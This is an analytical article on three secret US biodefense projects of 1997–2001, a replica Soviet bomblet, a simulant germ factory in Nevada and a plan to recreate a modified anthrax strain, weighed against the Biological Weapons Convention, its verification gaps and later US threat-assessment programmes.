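# Secret US biodefense experiments of 1997–2001 and suspicion of treaty violations

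## What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids and permits

Between 1997 and 2001, United States government agencies worked on three secret projects that reproduced steps towards making a biological weapon. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts, and the Pentagon drew up plans to recreate a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had first made. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed all three projects in The New York Times on 4 September 2001. Officials called the work defensive and lawful. Critics, including some inside the government, thought that at least part of it broke the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring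 biological weapons. Others thought the work was lawful but that keeping it secret was a mistake. Much of the argument depends on a few lines of the treaty and what the drafters left out of them.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both made vast quantities of germ weapons. President Richard Nixon unilaterally gave up the American ones in November 1969 and confined the US programme to defensive research and development. The main international rule at the time, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of biological weapons but let states make and keep them. The BWC, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, banned making and keeping them as well. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), it was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category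 of weapons of mass destruction, and it now has 189 members. Its 15 articles require members, among other things, to destroy any biological weapons they have or divert them to peaceful purposes (Article II), to help nobody else acquire them (Article III) and to enforce the ban on their own territory (Article IV).

### The two paragraphs of Article I

Article I contains the ban. Each member undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two classes of items, each covered in its own numbered paragraph.

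The first paragraph covers germs and toxins, the poisons that living organisms make, when they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does. Type and quantity both count. A laboratory may keep live anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could hardly justify barrels of it. A microbe with no conceivable peaceful use would be unlawful in any quantity.

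Whether a culture is lawful under the convention depends on what it is for, so there is no list of banned germs. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a conference report by the analyst Richard Guthrie published by CBW Events, explains it in a background note. A state may hold anything relevant to the treaty only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet and techniques that did not exist in 1972, while allowing medicine and ordinary microbiology to continue. But an observer who finds a fermenter and a culture of anthrax cannot tell from these alone whether anyone has broken the treaty.

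The second paragraph covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" that are "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It does not repeat the exception for protective work. Purpose matters only through the phrase about design, which can be read in two ways. If the phrase describes the device, a copy of a germ bomb is banned whoever builds it and for whatever reason. If it describes the builder's intent, a copy made only to study how the original spreads germs may fall outside the ban. The CIA's model bomb raised this difficulty. The modified anthrax belongs under the first paragraph. The germ factory is harder to place because the Pentagon ran it with simulants, harmless substances that behave enough like a weapon agent to stand in for it in a test.

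### What the drafters left undefined

Article I does not contain the word "research." *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, by the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg, points out that a British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents and weapons, but the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text dropped the word. Article I does forbid members to "develop" an agent without a peaceful justification. Leitenberg finds no precise boundary between research and development that governments accept, so the ban on development does not draw a usable line.

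The article also does not contain the word "defensive". Its nearest term, "protective", is not defined either. Miller and colleagues count this as one of two significant loopholes in the treaty. The other is that the treaty came with no means of catching cheaters.

The convention clearly allows vaccine trials and forbids stockpiles of filled bombs. It is less clear about what officials call threat assessment, which means studying or reproducing an adversary's possible weapon to learn how dangerous it is and what would stop it. Testing a mask or detector may require a small amount of the real agent, and testing a vaccine against a new strain may require that strain. The treaty sets no threshold in grams for such work and no limit on the number or kind of tests. According to Leitenberg, nobody has ever settled how much testing, or what level of production, would show that another country's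 programme was offensive, given that the United States allows itself some of both for defensive purposes.

### What a suspicious member can do

A member that suspects another of cheating can consult the other state under Article V, either directly or together with other members, and all members have promised to cooperate in solving any problem that arises. Under Article VI, it can also ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate, and members have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

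Neither article gives the complaining state a right to enter a laboratory. The accused government decides what to show in consultations. An investigation needs the agreement of the Council, where the United States, Russia and the three other permanent members each have a veto. By Leitenberg's account, written in about 2004, the United States had never used either article, although it had repeatedly accused nine countries by name of running offensive programmes from 1988 onwards. It later raised the count to thirteen without identifying the other four, and it had not published the evidence for its accusations.

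The treaty has no inspectorate. Its only permanent staff work in an Implementation Support Unit, which collects paperwork and helps governments complete it. Members set up the unit in 2006 with three full-time posts. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records a fourth, which members agreed to fund from 2023 to 2027.

### The annual declarations

Most of that paperwork consists of confidence-building measures (CBMs), annual declarations that members agreed to exchange at a 1986 review conference, one of the meetings they hold roughly every five years. The measures are meant to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*. Each declaration covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. Governments report on high-containment laboratories, biodefense programmes, unusual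 outbreaks of disease, policy on publishing research, legislation, vaccine plants, and any offensive or defensive programme they have run since 1946.

The biodefense part goes back in substance to 1991, so it applied throughout the years of the three American projects. The current version is in UNODA's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures*. A government first states whether it has a biodefense research programme at all. If it does, it gives the programme's aims and funding and summarises the principal work, in areas that run from vaccines and detection to the behaviour of germs in air. It also states what share of the money goes to contractors and what they do for it. A separate form follows for each facility that devotes a substantial part of its resources to the programme. On that form the government gives:

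- the location, and the laboratory floor area at each safety level
- the number and type of staff
- the funding for research, for development, and for testing
- the publication policy and the past year's papers
- the microbes and toxins studied, and any outdoor work with aerosols

This information is extensive but summarized. A government need not list every experiment, and a general description of a large laboratory's work could leave out a small project. Members have recommended that basic research related to the treaty generally be unclassified, and that applied research also be unclassified so far as national and commercial interests allow. A government could cite those interests to keep a project classified.

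Many members do not send a return. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counted 106 returns for 2023 and 113 for 2024, the highest figures up to then, from a membership of 189. A government may restrict its return to other members, which keeps it from journalists and independent scientists. The CBM system includes no inspections to check a return against the laboratory it describes. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the declarations are not detailed enough to judge whether a state is complying.

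### Two weapons programmes under a defensive label

The treaty relies heavily on good faith, and members learned early that they could not count on it. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the treaty and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that hold the official instruments. According to Miller and colleagues, the Soviet government then built entire cities for germ weapons work, employed tens of thousands of people there, and turned anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons. In 1979 an accident at a germ weapons installation in Sverdlovsk caused an outbreak of disease. Iraq, which had signed the BWC but did not ratify it until 1991, began its own crash programme in the late 1980s.

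The Soviet and Iraqi governments both insisted that their programmes were defensive. American intelligence officials suspected otherwise, but they did not learn the full extent of the programmes until the 1990s, after several officials from the two countries had defected.

The label "defensive" had therefore failed as evidence of a programme's purpose well before 2001. A government with a real vaccine programme and a government hiding a weapons plant will both describe their work as defensive, because under the purpose test that is what makes it lawful. This does not mean that every such claim is false, or that small American experiments resembled the Soviet programme. But other states had good reason to want stronger evidence than a legal assurance, and the treaty gave them no dependable way to get it.

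### Verification in late 2026

In the 1990s, members began negotiating a verification protocol that would add mandatory declarations and site visits to the BWC. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block it. It failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 and continued its work into 2026.

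Even the report under negotiation would not create a verification system. In the October 2025 draft, the chair of the BWC Working Group proposed a second working group to devise one. Its mandate would cover on-site and off-site methods, mandatory declarations, ways of investigating allegations, and possibly a new international agency. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. According to the draft, CBMs can complement verification but should not replace it.

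By February 2026 CBW Events found a clear consensus that this second group should exist, but delegations disagreed over what it should verify. The United States wanted to concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, under which members promise to share biological knowledge and equipment for peaceful uses. Delegations also disagreed over whether to describe the future measures as legally binding.

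They narrowed some of these gaps over the summer. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, including almost all the remaining sub-paragraphs on what the verification talks might cover. The figure somewhat overstates the progress, because no state is bound by its agreement to a paragraph if the report as a whole fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he was still optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

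The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* listed a path towards verification among the matters still under discussion that day. If the delegates succeed, the result will be an agreement to hold further talks. Under the October 2025 draft, those talks would have to balance any power to investigate against the protection of sensitive national security information, so it remains unclear how much of a classified biodefense project an inspector could see.

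## The three secret projects and their disclosure in 2001

Nearly everything the public knows about the three projects comes from Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad of The New York Times, who learned most of it from anonymous officials. They published the outline in the newspaper on 4 September 2001 and more detail soon afterwards in a book, *Germs: Biological Weapons and America's Secret War*. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's chief spokeswoman, confirmed parts of the story at a briefing on the afternoon the newspaper story appeared (recorded in the State Department's International Information Programs' *Transcript*, 2001), and a Pentagon public affairs officer later answered questions about the germ factory. The security scholar Christian Enemark therefore slightly overstates the case in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* when he warns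 that the reporters' work appears to be the only public source on the projects. Still, when two later accounts agree on a date or a quantity, both have often taken it from these three reporters.

### Clear Vision, the model bomb

In the mid-1990s the CIA and other intelligence agencies began looking harder for information on foreign germ weapons, especially in the former Soviet Union, Iran, Iraq and Libya. The United States had given up such weapons a quarter of a century earlier, and according to Miller and colleagues, the government knew relatively little about how they worked. The agencies concentrated at first on the germs an enemy might use. In 1997 the CIA started a project, code-named Clear Vision, on the devices that would spread them. Its leader was Gene Johnson, a senior CIA scientist who had long worked with some of the world's deadliest viruses.

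Johnson wanted to know how much damage could be done by a Soviet bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs as a fine mist. Intelligence officials said the CIA had reports that at least one country, which they did not name, was trying to buy Soviet bomblets. The agency asked its spies to find or buy one. When they failed, it approved a plan to build a replica, and its lawyers concluded that the treaty allowed this because the intent was defensive.

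Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research contractor in Ohio, ran two sets of tests on the model to measure how well it spread its contents and how it performed in different atmospheric conditions. Citing *Germs*, Enemark adds that some of the work took place in a wind tunnel and dealt with how bomblets would fall after leaving a warhead. Officials told the reporters that the tests used only simulants. They also said that the model lacked a fuse and other parts and was unusable as a weapon.

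Those last two points may well be true, and they matter a good deal in judging the project, but both come from unnamed officials who had reason to make it sound harmless. Milton Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* says only that the tests "reportedly" used a simulant.

Battelle's results are not public. The reporters describe the measurements without giving results, and the CIA offered none when it acknowledged the work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests led to a better detector, a better mask or a revised estimate of the threat. In *Bioterror*, his December 2001 review of the book, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson similarly complained that the defensive value of all three projects was hard to assess without more detail.

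The White House learned of Clear Vision after it had begun. Some of President Clinton's aides doubted that the benefits justified the risks, but several departments reviewed the work and let it continue. After the tests ended in 2000, officials argued again over whether the model broke the treaty, this time without reaching agreement. The CIA closed the project in the last year of the Clinton administration while insisting that it had the legal authority to run such tests. The reporters give no reason for the closure, but either the completion of the tests or the unresolved legal dispute could explain it.

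Sources disagree on when the bomblet project began. Enemark dates the project from 1997 to 2000. Brian Nordmann (2008), in *The Tyranny of Experts*, a doctoral dissertation on how states misread each other's germ weapons programmes, dates it from mid-1999 to early 2001. The end dates nearly match, but the starting dates are about two years apart. Perhaps the earlier start marks the search for a real bomblet and the later one the work on the replica, although neither writer says so.

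Nordmann also repeats a claim that the Defense Department sponsored its own bomblet project at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland in the late 1990s. If the claim is right, Clear Vision was not the only American copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The claim has much less support than the account of the CIA's model, and Nordmann cites only one paper for it, by the biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg.

### Bacchus, the germ factory

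The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon agency that deals with nuclear, chemical and biological threats, ran the second project. This project is the best documented of the three because the agency let journalists see the plant. The New York Times and ABC News toured it before the story appeared. The following month, AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) described the room and quoted Major Linda Ritchie, an army official.

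The project's name stood for Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures, which writers shorten to Bacchus, BACUS or BACHUS. Ritchie described a signature as any change in activity that might let an outsider work out what is happening inside a building. DTRA wanted to learn how difficult and expensive it would be to set up a germ plant, and whether outsiders could then detect it.

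Accounts differ over which signs the agency was looking for. According to Leitenberg, the team was to buy the components, build the plant and run it without other governments, American agencies or international bodies noticing, and the question of detection covered every stage, from purchasing to operation. Nordmann objects to a passage in *Germs* that emphasizes purchases, arguing that nobody needs to buy equipment to find out how to order it. He thinks the intelligence agencies cared about emissions and other traces of a small plant in operation, and he notes that this view appears in the book a few pages later. *Building the Bio-Bombs*, a Texas Observer review of the book, describes one group building the plant in secret while a separate team worked against it, but wrongly assigns the builders to the CIA.

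The plant stood on the Nevada Test Site, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons until 1992. AlterNet's reporter walked through a disused recreation hall, past old pool tables, a bar and an empty barbershop, to a room about 20 feet by 10 that looked no fancier than an ordinary biology laboratory. The Times of London instead put the plant at "Camp 12" on the adjoining Nellis Air Force Range. AlterNet places it in Building 12-7 of the test site, so The Times probably named the right camp but put it on the wrong site.

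The team ran the plant twice, in November 1999 and August 2000, using equipment that anyone could buy. They grew two harmless soil bacteria, one of them a common ingredient of pesticides. Like anthrax, both form spores, the tough dormant bodies that let a microbe survive outside a host. The two runs produced about two pounds of simulant in total, a figure Enemark takes from *Germs*. Ritchie said the project involved no actual warfare agents, that nobody released the simulants and that none of the scientists fell ill.

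The reporters concluded that the same plant could have grown enough anthrax for a deadly attack, and the figures support their claim about quantity. But people making anthrax would also have to avoid infecting themselves, and a trial with harmless bacteria could not show how well amateurs would manage that. Ritchie thought that someone with no technical background would find the work difficult.

The project cost $1.6 million according to AlterNet and $1.8 million according to Nordmann, a small sum by Pentagon standards in either case. Sources disagree more about when it started. Enemark gives 1999 and AlterNet 1998, while the defence reference site GlobalSecurity, in *Nevada Test Site*, has DTRA beginning the work in 1997. The 1997 date cannot be right as it stands, because the Pentagon did not create DTRA until 1998. An older office may have had the idea first, or the date may belong to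 Clear Vision.

Pentagon officials were happy to publicise one of the two results: a small team could assemble a working plant cheaply from commercial parts. The other result has not been made public. Ritchie would not describe any of the plant's signatures, or say whether it had given off any, because the information was classified. This result had the most direct defensive use, since it bore on whether the government could catch somebody else building such a plant. Secrecy obviously keeps the information from people who might want to build one, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the experiment succeeded.

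Ritchie also could not say how many people had worked there, whether the tests were part of a larger series, or whether similar laboratories existed elsewhere in the country. She seemed surprised that anyone was asking, and told AlterNet, "It's not that exciting of a story!"

### Jefferson, the modified anthrax

The third project started from a Russian experiment. Russian researchers disclosed at a scientific conference in Britain in 1995 that they had put genes from another bacterium into anthrax. They published the work in the journal *Vaccine* in late 1997 and reported that the new strain was resistant to Russia's anthrax vaccine, at least in hamsters. They described the experiment as peaceful, saying that the two microbes occur side by side in nature and that they wanted to see what would happen if the two crossed. Leitenberg places the original work in the Soviet offensive programme.

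The article alarmed the Pentagon, which had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers against anthrax. The American vaccine is different from the Russian one, so the hamster results did not show whether the soldiers would be safe. The simplest way to find out was to get the strain and test the American vaccine against it.

American officials therefore asked for a sample through a scientific exchange programme. Miller and colleagues report that the Russians repeatedly promised it but never sent it. On the day of the disclosure, a transfer still seemed possible. According to a note that the Pentagon added to the transcript from International Information Programs, the Russian institute at Obolensk had applied in August 2001 for a licence to export the strain to the US Centers for Disease Control, and the application was pending. The transfer seems not to have happened. *Biological Threat Assessment*,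 an October 2004 article by Jonathan Tucker, still described Moscow's refusal to share the strain as an obstacle to cooperation between the two countries.

The alternative was to recreate the strain in the United States. The CIA drew up plans but hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was trying to turn the microbe into a weapon. According to Leitenberg, the army's main biodefense laboratory had already decided against repeating the Russian work because doing so might violate the treaty. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, took over the project. Pentagon lawyers reviewed the proposal and found that it complied with the treaty. Battelle, which had tested the CIA's bomblet, was to do the laboratory work.

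The DIA made the anthrax experiment part of Project Jefferson, which Clarke described as a broad effort, under way since 1997, to prevent surprises in biological and chemical warfare. Its staff studied the literature and consulted other experts. The project's existence was not classified, although many of its details were. Enemark and Tucker use the name for the anthrax experiment alone, which is why Jefferson can appear to begin in either 1997 or 2001. Nordmann mentions suggestions that the same project later produced the first analysis of suspected mobile germ laboratories in Iraq, and asks what else it covered if so.

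Writers also disagree about what the strain could resist. Enemark, Tucker, and Miller and colleagues all describe a strain that a vaccine might not protect against. Leitenberg adds resistance to antibiotics, and Nordmann mentions only antibiotics. The official justification for the experiment concerned only the vaccine.

The planned quantity was one gram or less, according to Enemark, again citing *Germs*. Clarke did not have a figure when a reporter asked for one. She said the convention made clear that "small, limited quantities" of a known agent were allowable, but that phrase does not appear in Article I.

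As of 4 September, the United States had not made the strain, and Clarke said no work on it was under way. The DIA's director wanted more legal review, consultation between agencies and briefings for Congress. Clarke indicated that the Pentagon planned to proceed once those steps were complete. A Bush administration official had told the reporters to expect final approval from the National Security Council later that month.

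The anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, began within weeks of the 11 September attacks. According to Leitenberg, the Defense Department gave the project its final approval in mid-October 2001, while the letters were still a national emergency. The letters must have strengthened the argument for testing the vaccine, but they did not prompt the project, which the DIA had taken up months earlier.

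It is unclear whether the Pentagon carried out Jefferson after approving it. Leitenberg records the approval but no result. Enemark writes that the project "was to produce" a small quantity of the bacteria, but soon afterwards refers to the strain as something the project had produced. Tucker, writing three years after the approval, still calls Jefferson a plan. None of them reports a test of the American vaccine against the strain.

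### The article and the book

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Review of GERMS*, Miller, Engelberg and Broad set out in 1997 to learn why the government was preparing to vaccinate its troops against anthrax. Enemark presumes that they had known about the secret projects for several months before the Times ran the story, because their book followed so quickly. The Times noted that the article was timed to coincide with the book. The article made the anthrax plan public while the government was still deciding whether to carry it out.

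The article names few of its sources. It names Bill Harlow, the CIA's spokesman, and Lieutenant Commander James Brooks, who spoke for the DIA and would say only that security at Battelle was suitable. It also names James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty and who gave his opinion of work that the reporters described to him. The reporters cite people identified only as officials for the failed attempt to buy a bomblet, the missing fuse, the doubts in the White House and the CIA's hesitation over the anthrax.

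The reliance on anonymous officials is a weakness, but a less serious one than it might have been, because they had served under both Clinton and Bush and included both defenders and critics of the projects. Even some supporters of the bomb tests admitted that the work had brought the United States closer to what the treaty forbids, which they had no obvious reason to invent. The government also did not deny that any of the three projects existed. The finer details have no such support, particularly those of Clear Vision, since no named official has described the device.

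*Germs* covers much more than the secret projects. It opens with a religious cult that contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984 and made about 750 people ill, then describes the vast Soviet programme and Pentagon plans to use germ weapons in an invasion of Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. Meselson called it "clear and informative". By the time his review appeared, the subject had become frighteningly topical. Miller had opened a letter at her desk and found white powder, which proved harmless, and public television had broadcast NOVA's *Bioterror* (2001), which followed the three reporters at work.

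### The official response on 4 September

On the day of publication, White House spokesman Ari Fleischer acknowledged a secret research programme on biological weapons and called it purely defensive, as RFE/RL (2001) reported. He said that it fully complied with international agreements and that the threat was growing, particularly to the armed forces. Describing the country's defences more generally, he listed medical countermeasures, detectors and protective systems, which such research is supposed to improve. His list did not include a model bomb or a germ factory.

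The article included Harlow's statement for the CIA. He acknowledged "laboratory or experimental" work to assess intelligence about biological warfare, and said that all of it was appropriate, necessary and consistent with the treaty. He added that the agency had briefed the staff of the National Security Council and the relevant committees of Congress. He did not mention a bomb, and his description would fit many kinds of work besides the bomblet tests.

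Clarke went further at the Pentagon that afternoon. She set out the history of the anthrax plan in some detail and said that the Nevada plant had produced only simulants. When a reporter asked whether the United States had made bomblets, she replied that this came under Clear Vision, "which is a CIA project", and referred the question to the agency. The Pentagon thus confirmed on the record the name of the bomb project and the agency behind it, but nothing about the device. The transcript mistakenly attributes her answers to "Mr. Fleischer", the White House spokesman, but its heading identifies her correctly, as does the State Department's summary of the same briefing, USINFO's *Defense Department Report, September 4* (2001).

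Reporters pressed her on how the public could be sure that defensive research was not also creating an offensive capability. She pointed to the legal reviews, consultations between agencies and briefings to Congress. Her main example was the anthrax plan, which had gone through several reviews and had not yet been carried out. Her answer was weaker for the other two projects, because officials had told The New York Times that even the White House did not know the full extent of the work.

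Clarke defended the secrecy by saying that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about American defences. She did not think the details in the press had harmed the programme, but she would not conclude that the Pentagon could safely talk about its other classified projects.

Clarke contradicted the article on one point. Administration officials had told the reporters that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason President Bush rejected the draft verification protocol. Asked whether the wish to protect these programmes had played any part in that decision, Clarke said "Absolutely not." But she then listed the administration's objections to the draft, and one was that it would reveal information about American biodefense. Her denial is consistent with this objection only if she meant that nobody had these three projects in particular in mind.

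## The case that the experiments were necessary and lawful

The officials who approved the three projects based their legal case on the purpose test. They argued that the United States wanted the strain, the germ factory and the bomblet to learn what an enemy could do and how to stop it. One Bush administration official told Miller and colleagues that the treaty allows research on both microbes and germ munitions for "protective or defensive purposes".

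That statement is a little too broad, because Article I's exception for protective purposes covers germs but not weapons. The legal defence is therefore stronger for some projects than for others.

### How the purpose test applies to each project

The anthrax plan has the best claim to have been necessary and lawful. Russian scientists had already made the strain and published the result, the Pentagon wanted a gram or less of it, and there was a vaccine to test. Enemark, who is critical of the projects in general, thinks this favourable reading is probably the fairer one. If vaccine-resistant anthrax counted as a type of agent with no peaceful use in any quantity, as a critic could argue, no law-abiding country could ever test its vaccine against a resistant strain, and a country that cheated would know that its victims had never checked their defences. It seems unlikely that the treaty's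 drafters wanted this result.

The germ factory produced only harmless bacteria, so the treaty's paragraph on germs causes little difficulty. The treaty also bans equipment "designed to use" germs for hostile purposes, and critics can point to the plant's fermenters. But a fermenter grows germs rather than using them, and the manufacturers designed these fermenters for ordinary commercial customers. This is a good argument on the wording alone, although Enemark considers the plant's legality questionable at best.

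The bomblet is the hardest project to judge. Its defenders could point out that it had no fuse and that the tests used simulants. In their view, the CIA had designed it to measure how a Soviet weapon spreads its contents, not for hostile use. Opponents inside the government thought the treaty banned any model of a germ bomb.

The CIA's Clear Vision project is easier to defend under American law than under the treaty. The 1990 federal statute on biological weapons covers delivery systems as well as germs, but Enemark points out that it exempts both when the purpose is "prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful". The treaty states that exception only for germs. Enemark suspects that the statute's wording may have led officials to believe that Clear Vision was legitimate. Congress cannot change the treaty through a statute, and the other members never agreed to the American version. But the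 statute was seven years old when the CIA began the project, so the agency's lawyers did not invent this reading to justify it.

### What the 1969 memorandum allowed

The government could also cite a policy older than the treaty. On 25 November 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, issued National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM-35), which put the renunciation of germ weapons into effect. It limited American programmes to research and development for defensive purposes, such as immunization and safety measures, but added that this did not preclude "research into the offensive aspects of bacteriological/biological agents" that the government needed to decide what defences it required.

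*The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* also quotes the study behind Nixon's decision. According to that study, even a purely defensive programme "would require some offensive R&D". The study associated an offensive programme with mass production, weaponization and the standardization of new weapons. Defenders of the later projects can therefore argue that when the United States went on to negotiate the BWC, it knowingly gave up the weapons but kept the right to study them.

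The memorandum is useful evidence of American intentions, but as an internal document it could not bind any other member of the treaty. It also refers to research into *agents* and does not mention bombs. In December 1975, after the treaty had taken effect, President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, issued guidelines on what it permitted. According to Tucker, these covered "vulnerability studies" and the development of masks, filters, detectors and decontamination systems, but did not authorize the creation of new pathogens or new ways of turning them into weapons. A defender could fairly call the anthrax plan a vulnerability study, since it concerned soldiers' vulnerability to an existing strain, but the bomblet fits that description less well.

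For about two decades the army's biodefense programme followed a stricter rule than NSDM-35 required. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) quotes a 1989 army report that prohibited the development of a more virulent strain "under any circumstance". A strain that evades a vaccine need not be more virulent in unvaccinated people, so the anthrax plan did not clearly break this rule. But the programme had long avoided such work, and officials who presented the plan as a continuation of settled policy left out the years under the stricter rule.

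James Leonard, the treaty's chief American negotiator, partly supported the defenders. He told Miller and colleagues that research on microbes or munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics, and called the work they described to him "foolish, but not illegal". He objected mainly to the secrecy. But Enemark cites him for the view that the treaty never legitimized making delivery devices for defence, so Leonard's support for the bomblet is less certain.

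### Why officials thought they needed the experiments

The officials' case that the experiments were necessary began with two events of the 1990s. Clarke (1999) described them from inside the Clinton White House in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*. Iraq appeared to be hiding a germ weapons programme. In Japan, a previously unknown cult called Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, and it had also tried and failed to attack Americans with biological weapons. In 1998 President Clinton launched the first national effort to build a defence against such weapons. Clarke acknowledged that many people thought the programme exaggerated the threat.

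The idea that defenders must study attack long predates these experiments. In 1942 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences wrote that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense". The committee thought that careful investigation would have to supply that knowledge if experience did not. The British government went further and held that offensive studies were worthless unless researchers took them to "complete realism".

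The argument is clearest for the anthrax vaccine. A vaccine prepares the immune system to recognize particular features of a microbe or its toxins. If someone gives the microbe new genes, it may do harm in a way that the vaccine does not block, even if the vaccine works against the ordinary strain. An American test would have been useful either way, because success would have let the Pentagon stop worrying about this strain, and failure would have let researchers start on a better vaccine before soldiers encountered the microbe in a war.

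Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in detecting hidden factories. The Soviet programme had occupied whole cities, but a terrorist group might use one room and equipment from a commercial catalogue. Analysts who have never seen such a plant do not know which purchases, emissions or other traces would reveal it, or whether it leaves any they could detect. Building and observing one gives them a baseline. It can also show that a detection method will not work, so that the government does not rely on it.

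The need for the model bomb is less clear. Knowing how far a bomblet spreads its contents would help planners decide where to put detectors and how many people to protect, and reports that a country was trying to buy the Soviet design gave this practical importance. But engineers can estimate some of this without a replica.

Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, make the general case for threat characterization, the official term for the laboratory side of threat assessment. They were defending a new programme at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but their reasoning also applies to the three earlier projects. Policymakers would like intelligence assessments to guide which countermeasures they buy, but Petro and Carus argue that these assessments are often unclear or late. The list of possible threats is also growing, because advances in the life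 sciences could strengthen state programmes while terrorists may pursue crude but effective methods.

A government cannot develop a vaccine or drug for every item on that list. Petro and Carus therefore want a way to check and rank the threats, ideally with experimental data on the actual hazards. This is a better argument than the simple claim that defenders must know the offence, because an experiment can show that a feared weapon does not work and save the government the money it would have spent defending against it. The argument holds only if officials will accept a reassuring result and the agency doing the experiments will not always find a reason for more.

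### How the practice became permanent

After the anthrax letters of 2001, threat assessment grew from a handful of secret projects into a standing duty of government. According to Tucker, federal spending on civilian biodefense was $414 million at the time of the attacks, and the request for 2005 was about $7.6 billion. In April 2004 President Bush signed Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 (HSPD-10), which set out the national biodefense strategy. It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk from new biological threats every two years and to review the country's defences and vulnerabilities every four. In a public summary, the government also promised "Red Teaming", in which defenders act as an enemy. This can mean writing scenarios or running computer models, but it can also mean making and testing pathogens in a laboratory.

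DHS created the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) to do much of this work. It is at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the army's long-established base for biological research. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* records that officials described four component centres in 2003, three in 2004 and two parts in 2005. The building houses one centre for threat characterization and another for forensic analysis, which tries to trace the source of an attack. In December 2006 Battelle, the contractor that had tested the CIA's bomblet, won the contract to run NBACC.

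Okutani, who interviewed officials, describes how the centre chose its experiments. Battelle had completed the first national risk assessment, which went to the White House in January 2006. The assessment ranked 28 human pathogens by the harm they could do and by the likelihood that terrorists could produce and spread them. Because some of the intelligence was uncertain, the analysts ran their model a second time without it, assuming that terrorists could obtain every agent. They then looked for where the model lacked good data. The centre turned those gaps into research questions and invited proposals to answer them.

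This produced between 35 and 50 projects a year. Most of the money went to work on traditional agents, with a small effort on modified and emerging ones. The centre's scientists reviewed each proposal, and an outside scientific body then judged its merit. Most projects were unclassified, although the original plan had been to classify everything. The centre classified work that drew on secret intelligence or revealed a serious weakness in the country's defences.

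Okutani gives one example of a practical benefit. Researchers identified a threat to the water supply that could be reduced by changing certain standards, such as temperature settings. The centre passed the finding to the Department of Agriculture, and a revised standard could be issued without publicly explaining the danger. If the account is right, this is what defenders of classified threat assessment say it can do. An outsider would have trouble confirming it, because the arrangement's value depended on keeping the weakness secret from everyone outside government.

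The new system also addressed a criticism that supporters of the earlier projects had made. Several officials had told Miller and colleagues that the research was long overdue but that the government had no central system for vetting it. The Pentagon had not even told the White House about its germ factory. A former senior Clinton official conceded that somebody should have been responsible for checking whether the projects were effective and consistent with the country's arms-control promises. The centre's scientific reviews dealt with effectiveness better than with arms-control compliance, because a well-designed experiment can still violate a treaty.

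### Tucker's objections and the replies

Tucker, an arms-control specialist, thought the whole approach could make the country less safe, partly because secret laboratory work on new weapons might lead rival states to do the same. He also doubted that the work was useful, even purely as a defence against terrorists.

He thought officials overestimated terrorists' skills. Public information suggested that al Qaeda's efforts were rudimentary and limited to standard agents such as anthrax and ricin, a plant poison. No state had ever given terrorists a finished biological weapon, and a state that did so would risk retaliation and lose control of what happened next. The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's germ attacks supports his view, since it shows that a group may badly want such a weapon and still fail to make one work.

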